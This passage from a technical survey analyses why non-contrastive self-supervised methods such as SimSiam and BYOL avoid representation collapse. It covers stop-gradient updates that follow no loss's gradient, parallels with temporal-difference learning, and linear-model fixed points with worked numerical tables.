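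The CIFAR-10 experiments separate the effect of alternation from that of the marginal term more cleanly than the earlier tests. Sabby and colleagues trained two independently initialized encoders in turn on the full bound, with no predictor, and both reached about 88.6% accuracy. When they removed the marginal term but kept the alternation, both encoders collapsed. Adding a trainable predictor to whichever encoder was learning prevented the collapse, even without the marginal term. When they removed SimSiam's predictor and replaced its usual loss with the full bound, accuracy was 88.43%, compared with 89.68% for the original.

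Alternation alone is thus not enough to prevent collapse, but adding either a predictor or a marginal term can prevent it. Sabby and colleagues conclude that the predictor acts as an implicit substitute for the marginal term. The experiments show that the predictor can replace the marginal term in preventing collapse, but not that it has approximately the same effect on the gradient, so the two may work differently.

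Their theory does not close this gap either. They prove that alternating updates on the joint term approximately increase the whole bound, provided that the joint term is concave in each encoder's weights and the marginal term changes slowly. They call these assumptions idealized and note that concavity fails globally for deep networks. The assumption about the marginal term is the more serious problem, because that term grows as embeddings collapse, until it cancels the joint term. Assuming that it stays nearly constant is therefore close to assuming that the embeddings do not collapse. The small decreases in the bound permitted at each step can also add up over a long run.

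### Where SimSiam departs from alternating minimization

Chen and He derived the alternation before adding the predictor. Putting the predictor into their loss changes what the best targets are. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta, h, \eta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,T}\left[\|h(F_\theta(T(x))) - \eta_x\|^2\right]$$

and for fixed weights the best target is the average *prediction*, $\mathbb{E}_T[h(F_\theta(T(x)))]$. SimSiam uses the embedding from before the predictor instead. If it used the minimizing target, again with one view in place of the average, the predictor would appear on both branches, the arrangement that collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

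The stop-gradient is therefore a natural part of alternating minimization, but SimSiam avoids collapse only because its target step does *not* minimize the loss. Grill and colleagues made a related point about BYOL. With an optimal predictor, choosing the target network to minimize the prediction error would make the target's output constant. BYOL instead moves the target toward the online network, so the target picks up whatever variation the online network has captured.

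The alternating account explains why training can treat the target as a constant and why a target that is an epoch old still works. It doesn't explain why a predictor on one branch keeps the embeddings from collapsing. Finding a better smooth loss wouldn't fix the remaining mismatch, because *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* proves that stop-gradient and EMA updates do not, in general, minimize any smooth function. To explain why collapse doesn't happen, we have to track how the encoder and predictor change together. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) does this for JEPAs by comparing a force that builds up features with one that shrinks them.

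## Does the update follow the gradient of any loss?

The stop-gradient changes SimSiam's update but not the value of its loss. In 2020 Grill and colleagues conjectured that BYOL's updates are not the gradient of any loss, and a proof followed in 2025. If there were such a loss and it gave constant outputs a bad score, training would avoid collapse because collapse would be a poor solution. Some quantity can still fall steadily during training even when the updates are not its gradient.

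### A test for gradients

An update rule assigns a direction to every setting of the weights. If these directions are the slopes of a single smooth landscape, their components have to agree with each other. For a loss $L(a, b)$ with two weights, the slope along $a$ changes with $b$ at the same rate as the slope along $b$ changes with $a$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

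These are the cross derivatives. If they differ anywhere, no smooth loss has those slopes.

The smallest version of SimSiam already fails this test. Let each view be a single number, $x_1 = s + n_1$ and $x_2 = s + n_2$, where the shared signal $s$ has variance 1 and the independent noises $n_1$ and $n_2$ have variance $v$, all with mean zero. The encoder multiplies its input by a weight $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. This is the one-dimensional case of the linear model that Tian and colleagues analyzed. With half the squared distance as the loss,

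$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}\left[(pwx_1 - wx_2)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2\left[(1+v)p^2 - 2p + (1+v)\right]$$

The stop-gradient treats $wx_2$ as a constant, which leaves these two slopes:

$$G_w = p\left(p(1+v)w - w\right), \qquad G_p = w\left(p(1+v)w - w\right)$$

Training moves $w$ and $p$ in the opposite directions. The cross derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial G_w}{\partial p} = 2(1+v)pw - w, \qquad \frac{\partial G_p}{\partial w} = 2(1+v)pw - 2w$$

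The two expressions differ by $w$, so the field is not a gradient unless the encoder has already collapsed to $w = 0$. Giving the predictor its own learning rate doesn't change this, because no pair of positive, constant rates makes the two expressions equal at every $p$.

The update does not follow the gradient of any loss. If it did, adding up the slopes along a path would give the change in that loss, so every path between the same two points would give the same total. But with $v = 1$, going from $w = 1, p = 0$ to $w = 2, p = 1$ gives a total of 0 if $w$ rises first and 1.5 if $p$ rises first.

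### BYOL's conjecture and adversarial networks

Grill and colleagues compared BYOL to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to produce fake images and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Each network has its own objective, and the two do not jointly minimize any single loss. In a toy example, one player adjusts $a$ to lower the product $ab$, while the other adjusts $b$ to raise it. The players' slopes are $b$ and $-a$. Their cross derivatives, $1$ and $-1$, would be equal if both slopes came from one loss. With very small steps, the players keep circling $a = b = 0$.

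In BYOL, the target network follows the online network rather than opposing it. But the averaging rule that moves the target is not designed to reduce the prediction error, and this also breaks the symmetry. In the scalar example, if the target has its own weight $c$, the loss's slope with respect to $p$ becomes $w((1+v)pw - c)$, which changes with $c$ at the rate $-w$. The averaging rule pulls $c$ toward $w$ regardless of $p$, so the target's update changes with $p$ at the rate 0, and the cross derivatives again differ by $w$.

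For a fixed $c$, the updates of $w$ and $p$ do pass the test, because they are the gradient of a prediction error with a fixed target. Each step of BYOL therefore descends a loss, but that loss changes as the target moves.

### What the proof establishes

Jean Ponce, Basile Terver, Martial Hebert and Michael Arbel proved the general result in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. Proposition 3.1 covers the original loss, and Proposition 3.2 covers every other smooth loss.

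Proposition 3.1 states that the stop-gradient and EMA procedures do not, in general, minimize the original loss, and that if they converge, the solution is in general not a collapsed one with zero loss. The EMA decay rate has to stay constant or settle at a value other than 1. (BYOL's own schedule ends at exactly 1, so it falls outside this assumption.)

The update omits the part of the original loss's gradient that passes through the target. Training stops when the remaining part is zero, even if the omitted part is not. In the scalar example, training stops at $p = 1/(1+v)$ with $w$ still nonzero. The original loss then has a slope of $w\left(1 + v - \frac{1}{1+v}\right)$ along $w$, so shrinking the encoder would still lower that loss.

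If $v = 0$, the two views are identical and this slope is zero. Ponce and colleagues allow for such exceptions with the phrase "in general", by which they mean that a property holds for all generic data but may fail for special data that satisfy particular equations. For Proposition 3.1, they take a linear model at a resting point and add a little independent noise to the target view. The resting point doesn't depend on the variance of the target view, so it does not move, but the slope of the original loss there becomes nonzero.

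The argument shows that resting points other than collapse exist and that they do not minimize the original loss, but it doesn't show that training reaches them. In 10,000 simulated runs of a linear model with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, 18% of the stop-gradient runs and 7.2% of the EMA runs ended with all weights at zero.

Proposition 3.2 proves the conjecture that BYOL's updates are not the gradient of any smooth function. It makes four assumptions:

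- The loss is half the squared distance, plus ordinary weight decay.
- The encoder and predictor are smooth functions of their weights.
- Each network ends in a linear layer.
- Neither network outputs zero for all weights and inputs.

In the proof, the gap between the cross derivatives for a whole network is the average, over pairs of views, of the product of two derivatives, that of the target embedding with respect to the encoder's weights and that of the prediction with respect to the predictor's weights. In the scalar example, these derivatives are $x_2$ and $wx_1$, and their average product is $w$.

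Ponce and colleagues show that this product cannot be zero everywhere. If the average is zero for some dataset, mixing in an arbitrarily small share of other data makes it nonzero. For linear networks, the gap vanishes only if the encoder removes everything correlated between the two views. Data with uncorrelated views would be an exception, but the methods train on pairs of views because the views have something in common.

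SimSiam and BYOL also scale their outputs to length one and swap the views. Ponce and colleagues state that neither change affects their conclusions, but they don't give a separate proof for scaled outputs, which are no longer the direct output of a linear layer. Proposition 3.2 as stated also doesn't cover V-JEPA's loss, which uses absolute instead of squared distances. The mechanism is the same in all these cases, so it would be surprising if any of these updates followed the gradient of a loss.

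### The loss during a long video run

Ponce and colleagues tested the procedures by running the V-JEPA code for 300,000 iterations on two collections of short videos of human actions, Kinetics710 and Something-Something v2. They trained one network with a stop-gradient alone and another with an EMA target. During training, they recorded the original loss, the size of each weight change, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings using labels.

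| | Stop-gradient alone | EMA target |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | Lowest early in training | Lowest early in training |
| Weight changes | Did not shrink to zero | Did not shrink to zero |
| Classification accuracy | Rose, then fell late in training | Rose, then leveled off |

The EMA version also reached better accuracy. In both runs, the classifier kept improving for a while after the loss had passed its minimum, so a low loss was a poor guide to embedding quality.

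The weights never settled, but this is less informative. The experiment used a fixed learning rate of 0.0001, whereas the usual V-JEPA schedule reduces the rate over time. With a fixed rate, noise from the random batches of videos would keep the weights moving even if training followed the gradient of an ordinary loss. A run with a decaying rate would separate this noise from any motion caused by the stop-gradient.

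### A quantity that falls without being the loss

A failed gradient test doesn't mean that training wanders aimlessly. In the scalar example without weight decay, $(1-(1+v)p)^2$ never increases. Its rate of change under very small steps is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(1-(1+v)p\right)^2 = -2(1+v)w^2\left(1-(1+v)p\right)^2 \leq 0$$

The quantity reaches zero when the predictor is optimal for the noise in the views. Dividing the original loss by $w^2$ gives the prediction error relative to the size of the embeddings. This relative error equals a constant plus $(1-(1+v)p)^2/(2(1+v))$. Training lowers it even when the original loss goes up.

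In two runs with $v = 1$, the slopes $G_w$ and $G_p$ are in the ratio $p$ to $w$, so $w^2 - p^2$ stays constant and determines where each run ends.

| Start | End | Original loss | $(1-2p)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1,\ p = 0.25$ | $w = 1.09,\ p = 0.5$ | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.25 to 0 |
| $w = 0.5,\ p = 1$ | $w = 0,\ p = 0.87$ | 0.25 to 0 | 1 to 0.54 |

The first run keeps its signal but ends with a higher loss than it started with, while the second collapses and reaches the minimum loss of zero. The relative error falls in both, so a steadily decreasing quantity doesn't by itself rule out collapse. With weight decay, even the relative error can rise, because the decay pulls $p$ away from its optimal value.

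A Lyapunov function is a quantity that a process never increases. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo et al., 2024) describes it as a surrogate loss. Unlike a true loss, it only has to go down along the path that training takes, so its gradient need not match the updates. In the scalar example, $(1-(1+v)p)^2$ has zero gradient with respect to $w$, but training still changes $w$.

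A more informative quantity exists in some larger models. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a linear encoder that learns to predict the embedding of the next state of an environment. They assumed that the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of embeddings, one row per state, and $P^\pi$ the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another. If the columns of $\Phi$ start at length one and at right angles, they stay that way, which rules out collapse. If all starting states are equally likely and $P^\pi$ is also symmetric, this quantity never decreases:

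$$f(\Phi) = \mathrm{Tr}\left[(\Phi^\top P^\pi \Phi)^\top(\Phi^\top P^\pi \Phi)\right]$$

The function $f$ is largest when the embeddings capture the $k$ strongest patterns in how states follow one another, where $k$ is the number of columns. In this setting, the encoder's update is proportional to the gradient of $f$ after removing the part that would change the columns' lengths or the angles between them. This doesn't contradict Proposition 3.2, which concerns the encoder and predictor training together. Here the predictor is recomputed from the encoder at every moment, so the encoder alone determines it.

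The result also depends on its assumptions. Tang and colleagues found that $f$ can fall when $P^\pi$ is not symmetric, and that training can settle at a point that misses the strongest pattern. Khetarpal and colleagues call the full set of assumptions "quite strong and impractical", but consider the resulting account useful.

### An approximate goal: latent distribution matching

Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, nevertheless assign BYOL and SimSiam a goal. In their framework, an encoder should make the distribution of its embeddings match a chosen model. For BYOL and SimSiam the goal, which training should *maximize*, is

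$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(z' \mid z)\right] + H[z' \mid z]$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of one view's embedding $z'$ from the other view's embedding $z$. The second is the conditional entropy, which measures how spread out $z'$ remains once $z$ is known. This term penalizes collapse because the entropy of a continuous quantity falls without limit as its values concentrate at a single point.

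Entropy is hard to compute, so Mikulasch and Zenke estimate it with the predictor itself. A good predictor describes the distribution of $z'$ given $z$, so the average of $-\log P_\theta(z' \mid z)$ approximates the entropy. They hold the predictor and its input constant in this estimate:

$$\hat{H} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_{\mathrm{sg}(\theta)}(z' \mid \mathrm{sg}(z))\right]$$

The prediction term and $\hat{H}$ have opposite gradients through $z'$, which cancel when the two terms are added. Only the gradient through the prediction remains, and this is exactly the stop-gradient update. On this account, the stop-gradient removes the pull toward collapse because it implicitly adds an entropy reward of the same strength.

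This does not conflict with Proposition 3.2, although it looks like the loss that the proposition rules out. The prediction term and $\hat{H}$ are equal in size and opposite in sign, so their sum is zero for every network and has zero gradient. The update comes from differentiating the sum while holding parts of it constant, so Mikulasch and Zenke claim only that the two sides are "equal in derivative". The true goal $F$ is an ordinary function, but the update follows its gradient only approximately, and only if the predictor learns faster than the encoder and matches the current distribution of embeddings.

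The scalar example shows how far off the approximation can be. Suppose the predictor is optimal but its assumed error variance is fixed. The true goal $F$ is then highest at one size of $w$, where the real errors have that variance, but the stop-gradient update is zero at every $w$. If the predictor also learns the variance, the disagreement disappears, because $F$ is then equally high at every nonzero $w$.

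Experiments partly support the approximation. On synthetic videos of a moving dot, Mikulasch and Zenke compared the gradient of the stop-gradient entropy estimate with the gradient of a separate estimate based on distances between neighboring embeddings. The two gradients pointed in similar directions, and their alignment improved as the predictor became more accurate. In a harder task with nonlinear motion, the stop-gradient method recovered the true positions only approximately.

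Grill and colleagues had found a related objective for BYOL. If the predictor is optimal, the online network's updates reduce the variance that remains in the target embedding once the online embedding is known. Discarding information from the online embedding cannot reduce that variance, so this objective does not favor a constant online network. It, too, holds only for the current target.

### The same problem in temporal-difference learning

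Reinforcement learning researchers had worked with updates of this kind for decades, and BYOL borrowed its slowly moving target from their field. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, a program estimates the value $V$ of each state, the total future reward it can expect. After moving from state $s$ to $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, it adjusts $V(s)$ toward $r + \gamma V(s')$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The target depends on the program's own estimates, but the update treats it as a constant.

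Temporal difference updates can fail the gradient test too. Suppose an environment cycles through three states, A, B and C. The update for A depends on the value of B, but the update for B depends on C and not on A, so the cross derivatives for A and B differ. Each step still descends a loss with a fixed target, as *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) points out, and the same is true of BYOL.

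TD learning can still converge. In *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) studied value estimates that are linear in their weights, trained on states in proportion to how often the program visits them. They found a quadratic function whose gradient makes exactly as much progress toward the solution as the average TD update does. The two directions differ only by a component perpendicular to the line from the weights to the solution.

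Such guarantees depend on the setting. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) notes that TD updates with more general function approximation can diverge or oscillate even without sampling noise, but proves that a noisy version converges with very wide two-layer networks. Outside reinforcement learning, *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines four stop-gradient methods for training few-step image generators. None of the updates is the gradient of any twice-differentiable objective, yet all four converge to the correct solution in an idealized model with unlimited capacity.

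These proofs don't apply to BYOL, because in the other methods something outside the network determines the correct output. For the image generators it is the training data, and for TD learning it is the reward. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) identifies the missing reward as the reason predicting one's own embeddings has a constant solution. If every reward in TD learning were zero, the correct value of every state would also be zero, so a guarantee of convergence would guarantee a constant output.

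## How does a linear model escape collapse?

In the one-number version of SimSiam, with encoder weight $w$ and predictor weight $p$, one pair of starting weights kept its signal and another collapsed. Tian and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, a much larger linear model splits into many copies of this small one. Each copy keeps its signal if its encoder and predictor weights start large enough to increase each other faster than weight decay shrinks them.

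### Three matrices in motion

The encoder $W$, the predictor $P$ and the target network $\bar W$ are each a single matrix with no bias term. The loss is half the squared distance between the prediction $PWx_1$ and the target $\bar Wx_2$, with a stop-gradient on the target.

Two more matrices describe the data. $\Sigma$ measures how the average view of an image varies from one image to the next, and $N$ measures how the views of one image vary around that average. The alterations of the two views are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[x_1x_1^\top] = \Sigma + N$ but $\mathbb{E}[x_2x_1^\top] = \Sigma$. Differentiating the loss gives both gradients in terms of one matrix:

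$$D = \bar W\Sigma - PW(\Sigma + N)$$

$D$ is zero when $PW$ is the best linear guess at the target. With large batches and very small steps, training follows three flow equations, in which a dot means rate of change:

$$\dot P = \alpha_p D W^\top - \lambda P, \qquad \dot W = P^\top D - \lambda W, \qquad \dot{\bar W} = \beta(W - \bar W)$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the EMA target follows the encoder. For SimSiam, $\bar W$ equals $W$, so the third equation is unnecessary.

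The predictor's growth is proportional to the encoder, and the encoder's growth is proportional to the predictor. If both are tiny, both grow very slowly. The two are also tied together. Multiplying the predictor's equation by $P^\top$ on the left and the encoder's by $W^\top$ on the right produces the same product, $P^\top D W^\top$, apart from the factor $\alpha_p$. It cancels when we subtract one from the other, which leaves

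$$WW^\top - \tfrac{1}{\alpha_p}P^\top P = e^{-2\lambda t}C$$

where $C$ depends only on the starting weights. With weight decay the right-hand side fades, so the predictor cannot do all the learning while the encoder stays as it was. This matters because later tasks use only the encoder.

### Why the encoder shrinks without a stop-gradient

Suppose gradients also flow through SimSiam's target. The prediction error is $e = PWx_1 - Wx_2$, and halving $W$ halves it. A smaller encoder therefore has a lower loss, whatever the predictor does. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* turns this into a short proof. During training,

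$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|^2 = -\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 - \lambda\|W\|^2 \leq -\lambda\|W\|^2$$

so the encoder's size falls at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$, and every embedding goes to zero. Tian and colleagues had proved this earlier by a longer route. They wrote the encoder's motion as multiplication by a matrix and assumed that its smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number. (Any positive weight decay guarantees that.)

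With the stop-gradient, only the prediction's side of the error counts. Writing $q = PWx_1$ for the prediction and $z' = \bar Wx_2$ for the target, we get

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\|W\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[q\cdot(z' - q)\right] - \lambda\|W\|^2$$

The encoder can now grow, and it does so when predictions fall far enough short of their targets to outweigh the decay.

The same equation explains why SimSiam needs its predictor. Without one, $P$ is the identity matrix, and each prediction carries the noise of its own view, which the target doesn't share. Predictions then overshoot, the flow reduces to $\dot W = -W(N + \lambda I)$, and the encoder decays despite the stop-gradient. A trainable predictor can scale its output down until the overshoot ends. In the one-number model, that happens at $p = 1/(1+v)$, where $v$ is the variance of the noise. Tian and colleagues point out that the predictor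 changes the course of training without making the network any better at matching its target.

*A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that has no encoder, only embeddings that move freely. Combining a stop-gradient with a shared projection head makes non-collapsed resting points possible in this model.

### How the predictor lines up with its input

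The full matrix equations are hard to solve, so Tian and colleagues made three simplifying assumptions:

- The target is always a multiple of the encoder, $\bar W = rW$, where the *target ratio* $r$ can change over time.
- The data vary equally in every direction, with $\Sigma = I$ and $N = vI$.
- The predictor is a symmetric matrix.

The assumption about the target is roughly right in simulations, where the correlation between target and encoder stayed near 0.9 even with slowly updated targets and strong weight decay. The symmetry assumption also has some support, because unrestricted predictors became more symmetric during training. The assumption that data vary equally in all directions is false for photographs, but Tian and colleagues adopted it to make the equations solvable.

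Let $F = WW^\top$ be the correlation matrix of the embeddings that enter the predictor. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. If $F$ and $P$ have the same eigenvectors, each direction can be studied alone. The *commutator* $FP - PF$ measures how far they are from this. For two directions, take

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} s_1 & 0 \\ 0 & s_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} p_1 & b \\ b & p_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

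The commutator's diagonal entries are zero, and its off-diagonal entries are $\pm(s_1 - s_2)b$. It is therefore zero when $b = 0$, where the predictor no longer mixes the two directions, or when $s_1 = s_2$, where any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors of $F$.

Under the three assumptions, the commutator $L = FP - PF$ obeys

$$\dot L = -(LK + KL), \qquad K = (1+v)\left(\tfrac{\alpha_p}{2}F + P^2\right) - rP + \tfrac{3}{2}\lambda I$$

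If all eigenvalues of $K$ stay above some positive number $k_0$, the commutator shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2k_0t}$. The predictor's matrix and the correlation matrix of its inputs then come to share the same eigenvectors, which is called *eigenspace alignment*. The condition on $K$ can fail because the term $-rP$ is negative for a positive predictor. In simulations with little weight decay or a large $r$, the commutator sometimes grew sharply.

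Once the matrices align, their shared eigenvectors stop turning, and the system splits into separate pairs of equations. For each direction, let $p$ be the predictor's eigenvalue and $s$ the eigenvalue of $F$, which measures how much the embeddings vary along that direction:

$$\dot p = \alpha_p s\left[r - (1+v)p\right] - \lambda p, \qquad \dot s = 2ps\left[r - (1+v)p\right] - 2\lambda s$$

With $s = w^2$, this is the one-number model again, now with weight decay and a target ratio.

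### One example in numbers

As the memory of the starting weights fades, each direction approaches the curve $s = p^2/\alpha_p$, called the *invariant parabola* because a direction that starts on it never leaves it. Tian and colleagues later used this curve to design DirectPred, a method that computes the predictor instead of training it. On the parabola, $p$ alone determines what happens next:

$$\dot p = p^2\left[r - (1+v)p\right] - \lambda p$$

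Take a noise variance of 0.25, a target ratio of 1, equal learning rates and a weight decay of 0.1. The equation becomes $\dot p = p^2(1 - 1.25p) - 0.1p$. Its fixed points, where $p$ stops changing, are zero and the two solutions of $1.25p^2 - p + 0.1 = 0$:

$$p = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4 \times 1.25 \times 0.1}}{2 \times 1.25} = 0.117 \text{ or } 0.683$$

| Starting $p$ | Learning term | Decay term | Net rate | Where $p$ ends |
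|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.0088 | −0.0100 | −0.0013 | 0 |
| 0.15 | +0.0183 | −0.0150 | +0.0033 | 0.683 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.0800 | −0.0800 | 0.683 |

The fixed point at 0.117 is unstable, so training moves away from it on both sides. It separates two basins of attraction, which are sets of starting points that lead to the same outcome. Training that starts below 0.117 collapses, and training that starts above it ends at 0.683, where the embeddings have a variance of $0.683^2 = 0.466$ along that direction.

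The boundary exists because decay is always stronger than learning when $p$ is small enough. The encoder and predictor multiply each other's growth, so for small values the learning term is proportional to $p^2$, while decay is proportional to $p$. *Drive vs. Decay* expresses a similar balance in JEPAs as a ratio of the two forces.

In a network with many directions, some can start above the boundary and others below it. The result is then dimensional collapse, with a few directions surviving and the rest fading out. Changing only the weight decay in the example moves both the boundary and the final value:

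| Weight decay | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest $p$ that survives | 0.010 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Final $p$ for survivors | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.683 | 0.600 | 0.400 |

The two values meet at a weight decay of $r^2/(4(1+v)) = 0.2$. Above that, zero is the only fixed point and every start collapses.

### What each training setting helps and harms

**Predictor learning rate.** Without weight decay, $s - p^2/\alpha_p$ stays constant during training, so the starting values determine the outcome. If $s > p^2/\alpha_p$ at the start, $s$ cannot reach zero. Raising $\alpha_p$ makes more starting points meet this condition. The collapsing run in the earlier one-number example began at $w = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, with a noise variance of 1. With a predictor that learns ten times faster, the same start ends at $w = 0.42$ and $p = 0.5$ instead of collapsing.

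When the predictor learns much faster than the encoder, the encoder barely changes. Starting from $s = 0.01$ and $p = 0$, again with a noise variance of 1, $s$ rises to 0.26 if the two have equal learning rates. If the predictor learns a thousand times faster, it reaches its best value almost at once, and $s$ ends at 0.0103. Tian and colleagues connect this to an experiment in which they replaced the linear predictor with an estimate of the optimal one at every step. Accuracy on STL-10 was 40.67%, compared with about 74.5% for a predictor trained by gradient descent.

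On the parabola, $\alpha_p$ cancels from the equation for $p$ and from the alignment condition. So in this model, a faster predictor protects a direction from collapse only while the starting weights still affect training.

**Weight decay** makes more directions collapse and leaves the remaining ones smaller, as the table above shows. But it also removes the effect of initialization. Without decay, the predictor $p$ settles at $r/(1+v)$, which correctly shrinks as the noise increases, but $s$ can settle anywhere, depending on initialization. Decay ties $s$ to $p$, so the encoder also responds to how noisy the views are.

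Decay also helps the matrices align. With equal learning rates and $v = 0.25$, the eigenvalues of $K$ on the parabola are

$$k = 1.875p^2 - rp + 1.5\lambda$$

For $r = 1$ and a weight decay of 0.1, $k$ is positive at every $p$. With a decay of 0.05, $k$ is negative between $p = 0.09$ and $p = 0.44$, and a direction that starts with a small $p$ must cross that whole range to reach 0.746. Moderate decay can therefore be safer for alignment than small decay, even though it enlarges the basin of collapse.

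An EMA target lags behind the encoder while the encoder grows quickly, which keeps $r$ below 1. If $r$ is 0.7 in the case just described, $k$ is positive for every $p$ and alignment is no longer at risk. The predictor first moves toward a modest value near $r/(1+v)$. As the encoder's growth slows, the target catches up and $r$ rises toward 1, which raises the value the predictor is moving toward. Tian and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum.

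A lagging target also slows training and enlarges the basin of collapse. In the main example, with a weight decay of 0.1, lowering $r$ to 0.8 moves the basin's boundary from 0.117 to 0.170. If $p$ starts at 0.15, which had been safe, it shrinks for as long as $r$ stays at 0.8. Below $r = 0.71$ there is no nonzero fixed point, so a target that lags too far for too long can itself cause collapse.

### Tests with a real network

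Tian and colleagues tested these predictions by training BYOL on STL-10 with a ResNet-18 encoder and a linear predictor. Each run lasted 100 epochs, and they repeated each setting five times.

Alignment was measured as the angle between each eigenvector of $F$ and the predictor's output for that eigenvector. The angles shrank during training. The eigenvalues of $F$ also separated, some growing while others fell toward zero, as they would if directions had started on both sides of a boundary. These runs, which used an EMA target, show that alignment happens in a nonlinear network, but not that alignment prevents collapse.

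Changing the training settings gives a stronger test, because the theory predicts when a symmetric predictor should fail. With $r$ fixed at 1, the alignment condition does not hold while $p$ is small, unless something else compensates.

| Predictor | Weight decay | With EMA target (%) | Without EMA target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Whole network | 75.09 | 36.62 |
| Symmetric | Predictor only | 71.91 | 71.12 |
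| Symmetric | None | 71.76 | 43.04 |
| Unrestricted | Whole network | 74.51 | 72.85 |
| Unrestricted | Predictor only | 70.54 | 71.34 |
| Unrestricted | None | 70.62 | 71.36 |

The symmetric predictor failed without an EMA target, and two changes rescued it. Decaying only the predictor raised accuracy from 36.62% to 71.12%. The theory accounts for this because $p$ then grows more slowly than $s$, which makes the positive terms in $K$ larger relative to $-rP$. Giving the predictor a higher learning rate than the encoder also worked, on both STL-10 and CIFAR-10. Neither remedy is an obvious one to try without the equations, which makes these the best evidence for the model. (The failed runs had not collapsed completely, since chance on STL-10 is 10%.)

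Without an EMA target, the unrestricted predictor reached 72.85%, while the symmetric one failed. The alignment proof assumes symmetry, so it can explain why the symmetric predictor failed but not why the unrestricted one succeeded. Tian and colleagues left the asymmetric case for later work.

Removing weight decay from the whole network lowered accuracy with an unrestricted predictor and an EMA target from 74.51% to 70.62%. This fits the idea that weight decay balances the encoder and predictor. But weight decay often improves neural networks for unrelated reasons, and this comparison can't separate those effects from balancing.

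### The same fixed points with fewer assumptions

*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* also uses linear networks but drops all three simplifying assumptions. The data can vary unequally across directions, the predictor need not be symmetric, and the target need not be a multiple of the encoder during training. The target still equals the encoder at any equilibrium, so stop-gradient and EMA training have the same equilibria. These satisfy $P^\top P = WW^\top$, the matrix version of the parabola.

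Let $M = \mathbb{E}[x_1x_1^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[x_2x_1^\top]$. If the encoder has full rank, so that it discards no direction of the input, the matrix $S = W^\top W$ must satisfy

$$(MS + \lambda I)(SM + \lambda I) = G^\top S G$$

This is a system of quadratic equations in the entries of $S$, and for generic data it has finitely many solutions. Each valid $S$ gives a continuous family of encoders, $W = U\sqrt{S}$, where $U$ can be any matrix with unit-length columns at right angles to each other. Changing $U$ rotates or reflects all the embeddings together without changing the distances between them. Each family is an *algebraic variety*, a set of points defined by polynomial equations, such as a sphere.

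Spheres are exactly what appears when the input is a single number. With $m$ and $g$ for the one-number versions of $M$ and $G$, the nonzero equilibria lie on two spheres with radii

$$\frac{|g| \pm \sqrt{g^2 - 4m\lambda}}{2m}$$

For $m = 1.25$, $g = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the spheres have radii 0.117 and 0.683, as in the worked example. The outer sphere is stable, and the inner one consists of saddle points, so training can drift away from it.

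For larger inputs, Ponce and colleagues state that the equilibria are in general *asymptotically stable*, meaning that training returns to them after a small disturbance. This claim is too broad, because each equilibrium belongs to a continuous family and a small disturbance can move training to a neighboring equilibrium, where it stays. At best, training returns to the family. Some families are also unstable. If the input consists of two independent numbers, the equations allow one to be on its inner sphere while the other is on its outer sphere. This combination is unstable because the inner sphere is, and a slight change in the data would not remove the instability.

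The zero solution is also asymptotically stable, so even a correct stability result for the useful equilibria isn't enough to predict where a run will end. In the simulations described earlier, which used single-number inputs, some runs went to zero and all the others reached the outer sphere.

Arbel, Terver and Ponce (2026), in *PEIRA*, give a sharper classification and also drop the linear encoder. They let the encoders be almost any functions of the two views, but keep a linear predictor and assume that it is always optimal, given its weight decay. Training then always converges. Each surviving direction has a size of

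$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c + \sqrt{c^2 - 4\lambda}\right)$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the two views along that direction. This is the outer radius again, with $m = 1$ and $g = c$. The versions with a minus sign are unstable. Zero remains stable, and so do some equilibria that lack directions the encoder could have kept.

The starting scale should therefore matter, and Arbel and colleagues tested this in two ways. On artificial data with four directions to recover, they trained linear encoders for 400,000 updates with an exact predictor. The number of directions found depended on the spread of the initial weights:

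| Standard deviation of initial weights | $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions recovered, out of four | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

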